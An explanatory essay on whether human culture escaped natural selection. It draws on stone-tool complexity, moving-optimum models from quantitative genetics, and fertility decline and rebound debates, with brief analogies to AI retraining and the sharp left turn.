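For most of prehistory, culture changed slowly. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, and *Oldowan* tools, made by striking sharp flakes from a stone core, appear about 2.9 million years ago, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. The skill seems to have survived from then on. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost it.

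Preserving a skill is easier than improving it. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses the term "cumulative culture" only for cases where a group builds on earlier innovations until its members can do things none of them could have invented alone.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to find out when cumulative culture began by counting the steps in each way of making a stone tool. For comparison, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, tools made by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random. Any tool within that range of complexity could have been made without cumulative culture.

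ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, all within the range of the comparison group. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago it took four to seven steps, and the upper end slightly exceeded that range. After about 600,000 years ago it took five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around then, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

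The highest count rose from six to seven between the first and second periods, and from seven to 18 between the second and third. If we measure from the middle of one period to the middle of the next, the second rise was about nine times faster in proportional terms. The intervals are too similar in length to explain much of the difference. The calculation is crude because the highest count depends on how many tools have survived and been found.

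During the long slow period, genes may even have changed faster than culture. The most complicated toolmaking gained one step in well over a million years, while our ancestors' brains roughly doubled in volume between 3 million and 600,000 years ago. Steps and brain volumes are different kinds of measurement, so this comparison is only rough, but the stone tools show little if any sign that culture was changing faster than genes at the time.

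It also shows why a short cultural generation time does not guarantee fast cultural change. A young toolmaker could presumably have learned to strike flakes in days or weeks, and then shown someone else. But if each learner does what the teacher did, thousands of rounds of copying add nothing. The ratio of 300 from the breeder's equation depends on culture having as much inherited variation for selection to act on as genes have, and that was probably not true of early stone tools.

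Stone tools may understate how much early culture changed, because wood, hide and plant fibre rarely survive for so long. Early toolmakers could have been improving things that have rotted away. Still, the later evidence fits the date Paige and Perreault propose, 600,000 years ago. Hearths, controlled fire and wooden structures built with hafted tools also appear in the Middle Pleistocene, which includes that date.

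Some of the apparent acceleration since then comes from how change is measured. Perreault found that younger artefacts change faster than older ones, but archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely and measure them over shorter intervals, which raises the rates. Cultural change does sometimes speed up or slow down, however. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* tracks yearly changes in how players open the board game go. The pace rose steadily after the internet arrived, peaked briefly after the AI program AlphaGo defeated a leading human player, and then fell.

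Genetic change has not been steady either. Akbari and colleagues found stronger selection on immune and metabolic traits in the Bronze Age than before farming, and they suggest that new diets, larger populations and living close to animals were responsible. Cultural changes like these can therefore raise both speeds in the timescale ratio, although not necessarily by the same amount.

### How 40 and 100,000 can both be right

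Perreault's figure of about 40 and Pope's of about 100,000 are both ratios per human generation, but they measure different things. Perreault measured how much an object's size had changed by the end of an interval. Pope counted how many learning steps culture retains for each step of selection, not how much change each step produces.

Many steps of learning can produce very little measurable change. A potter who learns where to dig better clay may still make pots exactly as thick as before. If she makes them thinner and her daughter makes them thicker again, the average thickness is unchanged even though both have learned something.

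Pope's unrounded count is 120,000 retained brain updates per generation, and Perreault's ratio over 1,000 years is 42. The two figures agree if v, the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection, is about 1/3,000. One retained update would then change an artefact about 1/3,000 as much as one generation of selection changes an animal's body. That seems possible, but it isn't evidence for Pope's figure, because some value of v would reconcile Perreault's result with any count.

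Which figure to use depends on the claim. Pope wanted to explain why human abilities grew so rapidly once knowledge could build up, and data on arrowhead sizes is little help in explaining that. For a claim about how much behaviour changes during one step of the slower process, Perreault's figure is the better starting point because it rests on observed change. It is probably too low for fast-moving technologies such as computers, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

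## How large must the ratio be before selection loses control?

There is no single ratio at which selection loses control, because a slow process can keep up with a much faster one if it corrects enough of the difference each time it acts. If it corrects too little, it can fall behind even when the ratio is small. Whether the faster process keeps changing in one direction also matters, because changes that cancel out leave little to correct.

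### Three senses of escape

Escape from selection is a state in which selection no longer determines behaviour. That can mean three different things.

The mildest case is replacement, where culture supplies something that genes would otherwise have had to supply. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* (Fogarty and Kandler, 2020) gives the example of clothing. People probably began to wear warm clothes widely as they moved from Africa into Europe, some 500,000 to 600,000 years ago. At least some important genetic adaptations to cold became common in Europeans only in the last 3,000 to 8,000 years. Clothing let people live in the cold without waiting for those adaptations, and because it helped them survive and have children, selection did not act against it.

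Culture can also weaken selection. A good coat reduces the disadvantage of people who tolerate cold badly, so genes for cold tolerance have less effect on how many children survive. Kasser, Lala and colleagues (2025) call this masking in *Not by Selection Alone*. When culture masks genetic differences, chance has more influence on which variants become common.

The strongest sense of losing control is divergence, where learned behaviour lowers the number of offspring people have and selection fails to reverse this. Soares's example of contraception is a case of divergence, and the sharp left turn requires a loss of control of this kind.

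Replacement requires only that culture adapts before genes do. Divergence is harder to sustain because people who resist the behaviour leave more offspring, so culture has to outpace that genetic correction for as long as the divergence lasts.

### A target that keeps moving

Biologists have a model of a slow process tracking a fast one. Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger developed it in the 1990s to work out when a species can survive in a changing environment. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the model.

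The model assumes that one value of a trait, the optimum, gives the most surviving offspring. The optimum moves by an amount k every generation, and the population's average follows it. The lag is the distance between the two. Selection removes a fraction c of the lag in each generation, so

new lag = old lag − c × old lag + k

At first the lag is small, selection removes little of it, and it grows. As it grows, selection removes more. The growth stops when the amount removed, c × lag, equals k, which gives

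lag = k / c

From then on the population changes at the same rate as the optimum but stays behind it. *Polygenic adaptation in changing environments* (2018) finds a constant lag of the same form in a model of the many genes behind a trait.

The correction fraction, c, depends on two quantities. The additive genetic variance, V_G, measures the inherited differences that selection can work with. The width of stabilising selection, V_s, measures how far individuals can be from the optimum before they leave many fewer offspring. When V_s is much larger than V_G, as it usually is,

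c ≈ V_G / V_s

This makes the lag k × V_s / V_G, a result that *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* credits to Lynch and Lande.

For example, a trait with a standard deviation of 1, a genetic variance of 0.4 and a V_s of 20 has a correction fraction of 0.02, so selection removes 2 per cent of the lag per generation. If the optimum moves by 0.05 standard deviations a generation, the lag settles at 2.5 standard deviations.

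The lag takes about 34 generations to reach half its final size and about 148 to reach 95 per cent of it. With human generations of 25 years, that is roughly 860 and 3,700 years. During the first few centuries, it is hard to tell whether a population will eventually keep pace.

The same equation covers divergence, where the optimum stays fixed and culture moves people's behaviour away from it by k per generation. If selection removes a fraction c of the difference each generation, the difference settles at k / c.

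### When the population cannot keep up

A lag costs offspring. If the number of offspring falls away from the optimum along a bell-shaped curve, then

average offspring = W × exp(−lag² / (2V_s))

W is the average when the population is centred on the optimum, on a scale where 1 means that the population exactly replaces itself. Setting the left side to 1 gives the critical lag, the largest a population can bear without shrinking:

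critical lag = √(2 × V_s × ln W)

Multiplying this by the correction fraction gives the critical rate, the fastest steady change the population can survive. According to *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, an animal population whose actual lag exceeds the critical lag is shrinking and at substantial risk of extinction.

If W is 1.5 in the example above, the critical lag is about 4 standard deviations and the critical rate is about 0.08 per generation. An optimum that moves by 0.05 per generation lowers the average number of offspring from 1.5 to 1.28, so the population still grows. If the optimum moves by 0.1, the lag approaches 5 standard deviations, the average falls to 0.8, and the population eventually shrinks by a fifth every generation.

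Strong selection can make a population safer. Suppose the optimum again moves by 0.05, but V_s is 5 instead of 20, so straying from the optimum reduces offspring more sharply. The lag is then about 0.6, and individuals average 1.44 offspring. If V_s is 80, the lag approaches 10 and the average approaches 0.8 offspring. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that weak selection lets a population slip so far from the optimum that nearly every individual does badly. Extremely strong selection is also dangerous, because ordinary variation then kills many individuals even when the average trait is at the optimum.

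The usual estimate of the maximum sustainable rate is about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, and Kopp and Matuszewski think it is probably right as a rule of thumb. Faster change happens, but often with heavy losses. In one drought the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85 per cent of the birds died.

A more recent estimate is lower. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with variances, heritabilities and mutation rates typical of wild species. Each population had 10,000 generations to settle before the optimum began to move. Half went extinct within 141 generations after it began to move, and only 5 per cent lasted the full 240,000 generations. The survivors typically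 changed by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.02 after a correction for their unusually high mutation rates. Overall, they estimate that most species cannot sustain more than 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation.

Pagel and colleagues compare this with a theoretical critical rate of 0.022. For a bell-shaped curve, the formula for that rate needs a 2 under the square root, but they print it without one. If they also left the 2 out of their calculation, the critical rate should be about 0.031, which is close to the survivors' rate before the correction for mutation.

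The critical rate marks where a population goes extinct, which is different from culture taking control, so it doesn't directly answer the question about humans. In the basic model, the correction grows in proportion to the lag, so selection eventually matches any speed if the population survives long enough. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (Garnier, Cotto and colleagues, 2022) also considers a variant that comes closer to answering the question, in which the fitness curve flattens out far from the optimum. An individual far from the optimum then gains almost nothing by being slightly closer, so selection is weak.

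Suppose selection removes 2 per cent of the lag behind the optimum each generation until the lag reaches 3 standard deviations, and removes a smaller amount beyond that. It can then remove at most 0.06 standard deviations per generation. If the optimum moves by 0.07 per generation, the lag eventually passes 3, the correction shrinks, and the lag grows faster and faster. Garnier and colleagues find that populations collapse abruptly once the speed of change passes such a tipping point.

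*Failure of the fittest* (2026) adds a related danger for asexual species. If the optimum moves so fast that no individual has the best trait value any longer, average fitness drops by more than the usual loss from following a moving optimum.

### From the lag to a critical ratio

The timescale ratio can now go into the formula. Let R be the genetic generation time divided by the cultural one, and let a be the average net change in the optimum per round of cultural copying. Culture then moves the optimum by k = a × R in one genetic generation, so

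lag = a × R / c

If L is the largest tolerable lag, the critical ratio is

R = c × L / a

The table uses a tolerable lag of 4 standard deviations. All the inputs are illustrative, and the last column uses the earlier ratio of 300 for a trait that people copy monthly.

| Net change per round of copying | Correction fraction | Critical ratio | Lag at a ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 SD | 0.02 | 800 | 1.5 SD |
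| 0.001 SD | 0.02 | 80 | 15 SD |
| 0.001 SD | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.6 SD |

A ratio of 300 is harmless in two of these cases and disastrous in the other. Natural selection would rarely, if ever, achieve a correction fraction of 0.5, though retraining an AI system might.

The ratio of measured speeds can also mislead. Once the lag stops changing, genes and optimum move at the same speed and the ratio is 1, whether the lag is 0.6 or 10. A high ratio is hard to interpret too, since genes may be changing slowly only because selection on them is weak. For example, the shifts in genetic scores found in ancient DNA come to only about 0.0025 standard deviations per generation, an eighth of the lower limit from the simulations. Selection could still keep up with an optimum moving five times as fast as those scores did.

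Culture's speed should therefore be compared with the fastest change that genes could sustain. The critical ratio is then 1, but the fastest sustainable speed differs between traits and populations. Perreault's ratio of about 40 compares how fast artefacts changed with how fast animals actually changed, so it cannot show whether culture passed that limit.

### Steady change and fluctuation

Speed also leaves out the direction of change. Suppose culture shifts the best value of a trait by one standard deviation every generation, and the correction fraction is 0.02. If every shift goes the same way, the lag grows toward 50 standard deviations, and the population dies out long before it gets there. If the shifts alternate up and down, the population's average settles midway between the two positions and is never much more than half a standard deviation from either, even though the speed is the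 same.

Selection barely responds to the alternating shifts, which keeps the lag down. A correction fraction of 0.5 would increase the lag to 0.67, because each response would arrive just as the optimum moved back. Kopp and Matuszewski make the same point about random fluctuations. Genes that spread because they helped one generation are likely to harm the next, and the changes add up to little over time. When the swings are slow enough for neighbouring generations to face similar conditions, a population with enough genetic variation can follow them.

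Culture can also change without a trend. If the optimum moves 0.05 standard deviations per generation in a random direction each time, the lag is typically about 0.25, a tenth of the lag from steady movement at the same pace.

A fast culture that fluctuates around a fixed point can therefore escape in the sense of replacement without diverging. People's behaviour in any one generation depends on what they have learned, but selection can still determine the average it varies around. Culture carries behaviour away from that average only if it moves steadily in one direction, fast enough and for long enough.

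Selection can also lose control if the optimum accelerates. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) compares optima that slow down, keep a constant speed or speed up. If the optimum keeps slowing, the fitness lost by lagging behind it eventually falls to zero, and at a constant speed the loss stays finite. If the optimum keeps speeding up, the loss grows without limit and adaptation fails. A cultural trend that started well below the critical rate could therefore pass it later, even if selection works the same way.

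### Models with culture in them

In the moving-optimum model something outside the population does the moving. Culture can do that, but it can also help people adjust. Biologists call it plasticity when individuals adjust to their surroundings without genetic change, and learning is one form of it. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added plasticity to the model. If individuals make up a share b of every change by adjusting, genes have to deal only with the rest:

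lag = (1 − b) × k / c

With b at 0.9, the lag in the earlier example falls from 2.5 to 0.25. Pagel and colleagues report a prediction that great tits could survive nearly 0.5°C of warming a year by adjusting when they lay their eggs, but only 0.028°C if they could not adjust. Pagel and colleagues doubt the higher figure, which assumes that adjusting has no drawbacks for the birds and keeps working in extreme conditions.

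Plasticity also slows genetic change, so a low rate may mean that learning has solved the problem, not that selection has failed to solve it.

If culture instead only softens the penalty for being badly adapted, V_s becomes larger and c smaller. If V_s rises from 20 to 80 while the optimum keeps moving by 0.05 per generation, the lag approaches 10 standard deviations instead of 2.5. If a population that far behind then lost culture's protection and V_s returned to 20, its average number of offspring would drop to about 0.12, and it would almost certainly die out.

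Fogarty and Kandler modelled how a new practice spreads through a population in which everyone follows either the old practice or the new one. After a sudden change in the environment, the new practice is more attractive to copy. At each step, one newcomer picks somebody to learn from and one existing member dies.

The new practice often disappears by chance while it is rare. The formula implies that a practice twice as attractive as the old one dies out half the time if only one person starts with it. The new practice is more likely to survive if it existed before the environment changed, because several people may already know it. A population that preserves knowledge with no present use may therefore adapt more reliably than one that has to invent a solution, even if the invention would work somewhat better.

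They then let the practice affect survival. The old practice raises the risk of death by a proportion r, and the new one lowers it by a proportion q. The population shrinks at first and starts to recover, on average, when the share of people with the new practice passes

r / (q + r)

(The paper prints q − r in one place, but its equation for population size gives q + r.) With r at 0.003 and q at 0.005, the recovery begins at 37.5 per cent. Fogarty and Kandler call this cultural rescue. Even a practice too weak to save the population can delay its collapse, giving a helpful gene variant more time to appear and spread. Fast cultural change can thus keep a population alive long enough for slower genetic change to adapt it.

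Culture can also interfere with selection on genes unrelated to the cultural trait. Fogarty and Otto (2024), in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference*, modelled a useful gene variant and a useful practice, neither of which alters the value of the other. In one version, children tend to learn from the parent they resemble genetically, as when daughters copy mothers. Genes and practices are then passed down together, so a good variant that first appears in someone with the worse practice is less likely to spread through the whole population, and takes longer when it does.

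This effect is probably weak in most real cases. The association persists only if children hardly ever copy the other parent, and Fogarty and Otto doubt that children are so consistent. In their simulations of a neutral variant carried along by a useful practice, the most important error rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. They expect little effect without a genetic preference for one practice over the other, unless selection on the practice is strong.

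Genetic preferences can strengthen selection. If carriers of a useful variant also tend to prefer the useful practice, the variant and the practice help each other spread. Culture can also increase selection pressure on genes more directly. Fogarty and Otto describe how slash-and-burn farming created standing water where mosquitoes could breed. This made malaria a greater danger, and a variant that protects against it when inherited from one parent became more common, even though inheriting it from both causes sickle-cell disease.

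Culture may have both weakened and strengthened selection on skin colour. Kasser and colleagues discuss the theory that dark skin protects against strong sunlight, while light skin helps the body make vitamin D where sunlight is weak. Clothes, and perhaps ochre rubbed on the skin, may have reduced the need for dark skin. Inuit diets rich in fish supply vitamin D, which may have weakened selection for light skin in the far north. Early farmers' diets contained little vitamin D, which may have strengthened that selection. These are hypotheses, and Kasser and colleagues say researchers have yet to look for several of the genetic traces these effects would leave.

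### Can genes hold culture back?

If genes constrain culture, they do so largely through inherited differences in what people like, notice and find easy to learn. Fogarty and Otto mention a gene variant that makes coriander taste of soap, so its carriers are presumably less likely to copy recipes that use coriander. They also cite the Pacific atoll of Pingelap, where complete colour blindness is unusually common and people fish at night. The variant that causes the colour blindness also improves vision in dim light, which may make night fishing easier to take up.

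Selection can act on such preferences. If a custom reduces the number of children people have, those genetically less drawn to it will leave more descendants, and later generations will be less receptive to it. The formula k / c shows how strongly selection restrains the custom. If people hardly differ genetically in their attraction to it, c is close to zero and the custom can change behaviour a great deal before selection reverses the change. Selection can also make people more receptive to a custom. In Fogarty and Otto's model, when a useful practice spreads, so do the genes that incline people to copy it.

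Selection adapts people especially poorly to customs that keep changing. A gene variant that helps people live on a certain staple crop might give its carriers 2 per cent more offspring. If 1 per cent of people carry it when farmers adopt the crop, about 2.2 per cent will carry it 1,000 years later. If the farmers then switch to another crop, the variant loses its advantage before it becomes common.

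Selection can still adapt genes to the lasting features of a culture, such as what its crops have in common, even when it is far too slow to follow the details. Many staples are rich in starch, and Kasser and colleagues report evidence from ancient DNA that people may have acquired more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch, after they took up farming.

An evolved preference can affect culture within a single generation. Someone who dislikes a bitter new dish can reject it at the first mouthful. Slow selection can therefore produce a fast check on what people learn, and a high timescale ratio alone does not defeat that check. The check fails when circumstances change so much that the old preference no longer helps people reproduce. A taste for sweetness was useful when it led people to ripe fruit, but it also leads them to cheap sugar, and selection can change the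 taste only over generations.

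## Have humans escaped selection, and was speed the reason?

Humans have partly escaped selection, because culture now solves many problems before genes can respond. It is less certain that culture has permanently shifted behaviour away from reproduction. The best evidence for such a shift is the fall in birth rates, but that is only a few generations old and selection may eventually reverse it. The speed of cultural change explains how births could fall before selection responded, but not why people began to want smaller families.

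### The fall in birth rates

The demographic transition is a society's change from many births and many early deaths to few births and long lives. According to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, women could have five to seven children for much of human history, and high infant mortality kept populations from growing quickly. When societies went through the transition, births fell below the replacement level within one or two generations. The replacement level is the number of births per woman at which each generation replaces itself, usually put at 2.1 or slightly more.

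Genetic change cannot explain such a rapid fall in fertility. Suppose the average drops from five births to two over two generations. If births are spread among women at random, the standard deviation at the start is about 2.2, so the average falls by roughly 0.67 standard deviations per generation. Pagel and colleagues estimated that most species can sustain a change of at most 0.04 standard deviations per generation. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* attributes the fall to social and economic changes, such as women's education and paid work, later childbearing, city life, contraception and a weaker wish for children. How much each contributed is uncertain. In *Understanding variation in human fertility*, Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) think researchers know much more about how fertility varies than about why.

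This is the clearest human example of divergence, the strongest sense of escape, but counting births exaggerates it. In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, women have on average about two children who survive to adulthood, however many they give birth to. A country with 1.5 births per woman and almost no child deaths is only about half a child below that. The gap between the number of children people have and the number they could afford to raise is much wider.

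*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* notes that fertility in some countries has fallen below replacement and so far shows no sign of the rebound some theorists expected. The research institute IIASA reported in 2026 that births had fallen more steeply than expected even in the Nordic countries, once considered models for combining work and family.

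### Waring and Wood's three stages

In their preprint, Waring and Wood treat humans' escape from selection as part of a much longer history, in which culture gradually replaces genes as the main way people inherit useful traits. They divide this history into three stages.

In the first stage, selection favours genes that help people learn from one another, but limited mental abilities still hold culture back. Waring and Wood's best evidence is the long period when stone tools hardly changed. In the second stage, genes and culture reinforce each other. A larger brain can store more useful knowledge, and it becomes more of an advantage as that knowledge accumulates. Dairying and lactase persistence are another example of this stage.

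The third stage is cultural pre-emption, in which culture solves a problem before selection can. Waring and Wood's main example is the caesarean section. In the past, when a birth went badly wrong, the mother or child often died, which tended to remove any genes that made such births more likely. Surgery saves both, so those genes survive, and a daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. In their 2021 review, Waring and Wood describe the effect on selection as marginal.

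Some of their other examples involve problems that culture created. Dental care preserves people's teeth for longer, which can leave wisdom teeth without room to grow, so dentists remove them. Waring and Wood expect people to solve such problems with more culture, because genes change too slowly. They therefore expect people to depend on culture more and more.

The evidence is better for particular cases than for the overall sequence. Researchers have studied lactase persistence in detail, and there is evidence that caesareans affect selection. But the three stages are a conceptual model, and Waring and Wood call the replacement of genes by culture a hypothesis. They acknowledge that the scale of pre-emption makes data hard to collect. They estimate that humans recently entered the third stage and are still far from completing the transition, but they base this on examples and argument.

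They do propose two ways to measure progress. One is the share of fitness differences between people that comes from differences between their groups. The other compares the influence of culture and genes on a trait:

cultural share = C / (C + G)

C is the share of variation in the trait that culture explains, and G is the share that genes explain. If culture explains 30 per cent and genes explain 20 per cent, the cultural share is 0.6. Waring and Wood expect both measures to rise from near zero to near one during the transition. They concede that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. The University of Maine reports that their team plans a long-term project to collect data.

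The formula detects culture only where culture differs between people. If every woman who needs a caesarean gets one, access to surgery explains none of the differences between women, even though many who had one would have died without it. The formula could therefore miss pre-emption where it is most complete.

Pre-emption can replace or weaken selection without causing divergence, so culture could complete Waring and Wood's third stage without people leaving fewer descendants. Waring and Wood do predict weaker selection against people who have no children, because they expect a group's success to depend more on its skills than its size. That prediction is closer to divergence, but nobody has tested it over the long periods it concerns.

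### Selection on family size

Selection continues in modern populations. Where few children die, it works mainly through differences in how many children people have. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* explains that researchers can look for it by comparing how many children people with different genes or traits have. They usually count the children of women over 45 and men over 55, because younger people without children may still have them. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite studies, including one by Byars, Stearns and colleagues, that found selection on traits such as the ages at which women first menstruate, have their first child and reach menopause.

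Selection may have less variation to act on than it once did. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* points out that early deaths were an important source of selection until recently, and that widespread birth control has reduced differences in family size. It cites an estimate that genes account for only about 15 per cent of the variation in fertility.

Even so, selection could eventually undo the fall in births. In *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) argue that demographers are wrong to assume low fertility is irreversible, because genes partly influence fertility.

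Collins and Page worked out how fast births might recover with a version of the breeder's equation:

change in births per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the genetic heritability of fertility, and θ is the average family size counted per child. Large families contain more children, so they count more often in θ, which makes it larger than f. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman, but the average child belongs to a family with 2.5 children.

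Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent random events. In that case θ equals f + 1 whatever the average is, so average fertility rises by h² children per generation. With their heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years, that is 0.3 children every 30 years. The table shows how long a country would take to go from 1.5 births per woman to 2.1 under the same formula.

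| Heritability of fertility | Gain per generation | Time to go from 1.5 to 2.1 births |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 120 years |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 90 years |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 45 years |

When Collins and Page put this rule into the United Nations' forecasting model, the median forecast for fertility at the end of the century rose from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman for the world and from 1.83 to 2.46 for Europe. The forecast for world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Selection would thus return fertility to replacement in only a few generations, much faster than most genetic adaptations occur.

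One reason is that the demographic transition may have strengthened selection on fertility. Collins and Page describe a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the transition and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Inherited differences in the wish for children may have had little effect when almost everybody had large families, but mattered more once people could choose. Culture may therefore have lowered fertility while making it easier for selection to raise it again.

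### Why a rebound is not guaranteed

The formula assumes that culture won't lower fertility again. Collins and Page acknowledge this and suggest what might lower it, such as new medical technology or virtual reality attractive enough to change how much time people spend together. They also think people may be adapting to modern life, so that future changes would affect births less.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, doubt that fertility will rebound so reliably. They point out that under Collins and Page's rule, fertility should always rise in countries that have completed the transition, which did not happen in developed countries over the previous half century. In surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, they found that women's average number of children by age 30 was falling in all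 but two. In India it was falling in all 16 groups they compared, including those with the largest families.

They then show that a population can shrink even if it contains a group with high fertility. Let F be the average number of daughters of a woman in that group and p the chance that a daughter stays in it. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

p × F < 1

In one of their examples, women in the high-fertility group average 1.2 daughters, but only 80 per cent of those daughters stay. That leaves 0.96 daughters per woman, so the group shrinks. Some daughters of other women also join, which slows the decline but does not stop it. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

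American data show why p matters. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious Americans have larger families than other Americans, but that in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than women born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who are religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist built two models in which people inherit preferences and copy lifestyles from others. In the first, a new lifestyle with few children spreads quickly, but people who prefer larger families leave more descendants, so fertility recovers. In the second, new lifestyles keep appearing. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* explains that fertility then recovers, but not to its original level. Collins and Page add that a rapid supply of new lifestyles can keep fertility low.

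These models suggest a simple test of whether selection will catch up. If Collins and Page are right that selection adds 0.3 children per generation, fertility will rise unless cultural change lowers it by at least as much. Because genes would increasingly favour large families, a single invention such as the contraceptive pill would not be enough unless its influence kept growing. Otherwise, new cultural changes would have to keep lowering fertility.

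Nobody knows yet whether genes will catch up with culture. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, thought a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the beginning of a broad recovery. The steep declines in the Nordic countries count against that forecast, but a decade or so is less than half a generation, and random events and new customs can easily hide a rise of 0.1 children. Even a recovery would not prove that genes had caught up, because parents also pass on attitudes to family life by raising their children, and those attitudes can spread through large families in much the same way as genes.

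### Did speed cause the escape?

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* suggests treating how low fertility began, how it spread and why it has lasted as separate questions. Cultural speed helps explain the spread, because people can copy a neighbour's smaller family within a few years. It doesn't explain the beginning, since culture could have spread a preference for large families just as quickly. How long low fertility lasts depends on whether new cultural pressures offset selection.

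Explaining why human culture became so powerful raises a similar difficulty. Pope argued that death had erased nearly everything animals learned until humans found a way to pass it on. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit considers this speculative at best, because animals already had many ways to influence the next generation without changing its genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and mothers affect their offspring through conditions in the womb and the microbes they pass on. Offspring can also inherit epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect how active genes are, and young beavers can inherit a dam.

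Kulveit thinks imitation alone could transmit a great deal. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. If passing on more learning had offered the enormous advantage Pope describes, Kulveit would expect evolution to have exploited it much earlier.

He suggests instead that the decisive event may have come when culture began to evolve in its own right. This could begin once each person who picked up a practice passed it on to more than one other person on average. Practices could then spread, vary and compete, and human groups could discover useful things that genetic evolution had not found, such as the control of fire, symbolic language and trade between specialists.

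To show how this differs from Pope's explanation, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one exact phrase, 128 bits long, works as a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50 per cent. People there might be able to pass on far more than 128 bits and still gain nothing until somebody stumbled on the phrase. Their sudden success would come from the discovery, not from getting better at transmitting knowledge. Kulveit doesn't claim that human history went this way, but he thinks we understand the origins of culture too poorly to rule it out.

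A commenter replied that the other channels are far weaker than speech. Epigenetic marks adjust the activity of existing genes, and a dam changes a young beaver's surroundings without teaching it how to build a better one. An animal can learn what to do by imitation without learning why it works. The commenter proposed changing Pope's claim from "learning is lost at death" to "animals do not keep improving what earlier generations learned".

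The revised claim is more convincing, and the long stagnation of early stone tools fits it well. But it also brings Pope closer to Kulveit's position, because a culture whose members keep improving what they inherit is already nearly an evolving system.

By Pope's own method of counting, an animal with two brain updates a second and a five-year generation has more than 300 million updates per generation of selection. Many animals must have had such huge ratios without developing anything like human culture. Humans became able to build much more on earlier learning, and this change made culture powerful. Culture's speed was at least partly an effect of the same change.

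### Is "escape" the right description?

Calling low fertility an escape from selection assumes that the goal of selection is to maximise offspring, which the writer Kaj Sotala disputes. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the favoured trait can change with the circumstances. For example, dark moths became more common when soot blackened English cities, because birds had more trouble seeing them, but pale moths regained the advantage when the air became cleaner.

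Sotala thinks selection gave humans several desires, including for sex, for children and for things that compete with children. People have always weighed these against one another. Foragers, who must carry small children from camp to camp, generally have fewer children than farmers, whose children can work. People also deliberately limited family size long before modern contraception. In one study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Modern people may therefore have few children because their evolved desires are responding to new circumstances. Sotala cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them.

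The best answer to Sotala is that people can keep all their old desires without getting the results those desires used to produce. Moths change colour because certain colours help them survive and reproduce. Selection likewise preserved human desires because they tended to produce surviving offspring. If the same desires now lead people to have fewer children than they easily could, the link between those desires and reproduction has weakened, even if selection never had a goal.

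Another commenter used sperm donation to show how weak the connection can be. A man can father hundreds of children this way with little effort, yet almost no men try to. The commenter also rejected the comparison between infanticide and contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Sotala replied that sperm banks did not exist when human desires evolved. This explains why men ignore the opportunity, but it also supports the point that old desires can have very different results in new surroundings.

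Sotala accepts that behaviour can drift from its original function when circumstances change, but he denies that the human case shows it will usually drift beyond recognition. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Humans have diverged enormously if judged by the number of offspring they could have, but what they want has changed much less.

### What the human case can support

The fall in births gives a rough estimate of the timescale ratio for fertility, the trait with the strongest evidence of divergence. If births fall from five to two over two generations, culture lowers the average by 1.5 per generation. By Collins and Page's rule, selection raises it by 0.3 per generation, so the ratio is 5. If births instead fall from seven to two in one generation, and heritability is only 0.15, the ratio is about 33.

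These figures are illustrative. Measuring surviving children instead of births would lower them, while the very low heritability before the transition would raise them. Still, they suggest that culture could overwhelm selection on family size at a ratio far below 100,000, and possibly below Perreault's 40. If speed was responsible, the critical ratio for this trait was at most the ratio at which births fell, and could have been much lower.

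Culture also changed much faster than genes for a long time without producing small families. The people who made most of Perreault's arrowheads and pots lived before the demographic transition, when fertility was high. The same overall cultural speed can therefore accompany high or low fertility, depending on what people copy and how it affects the number of children they have.

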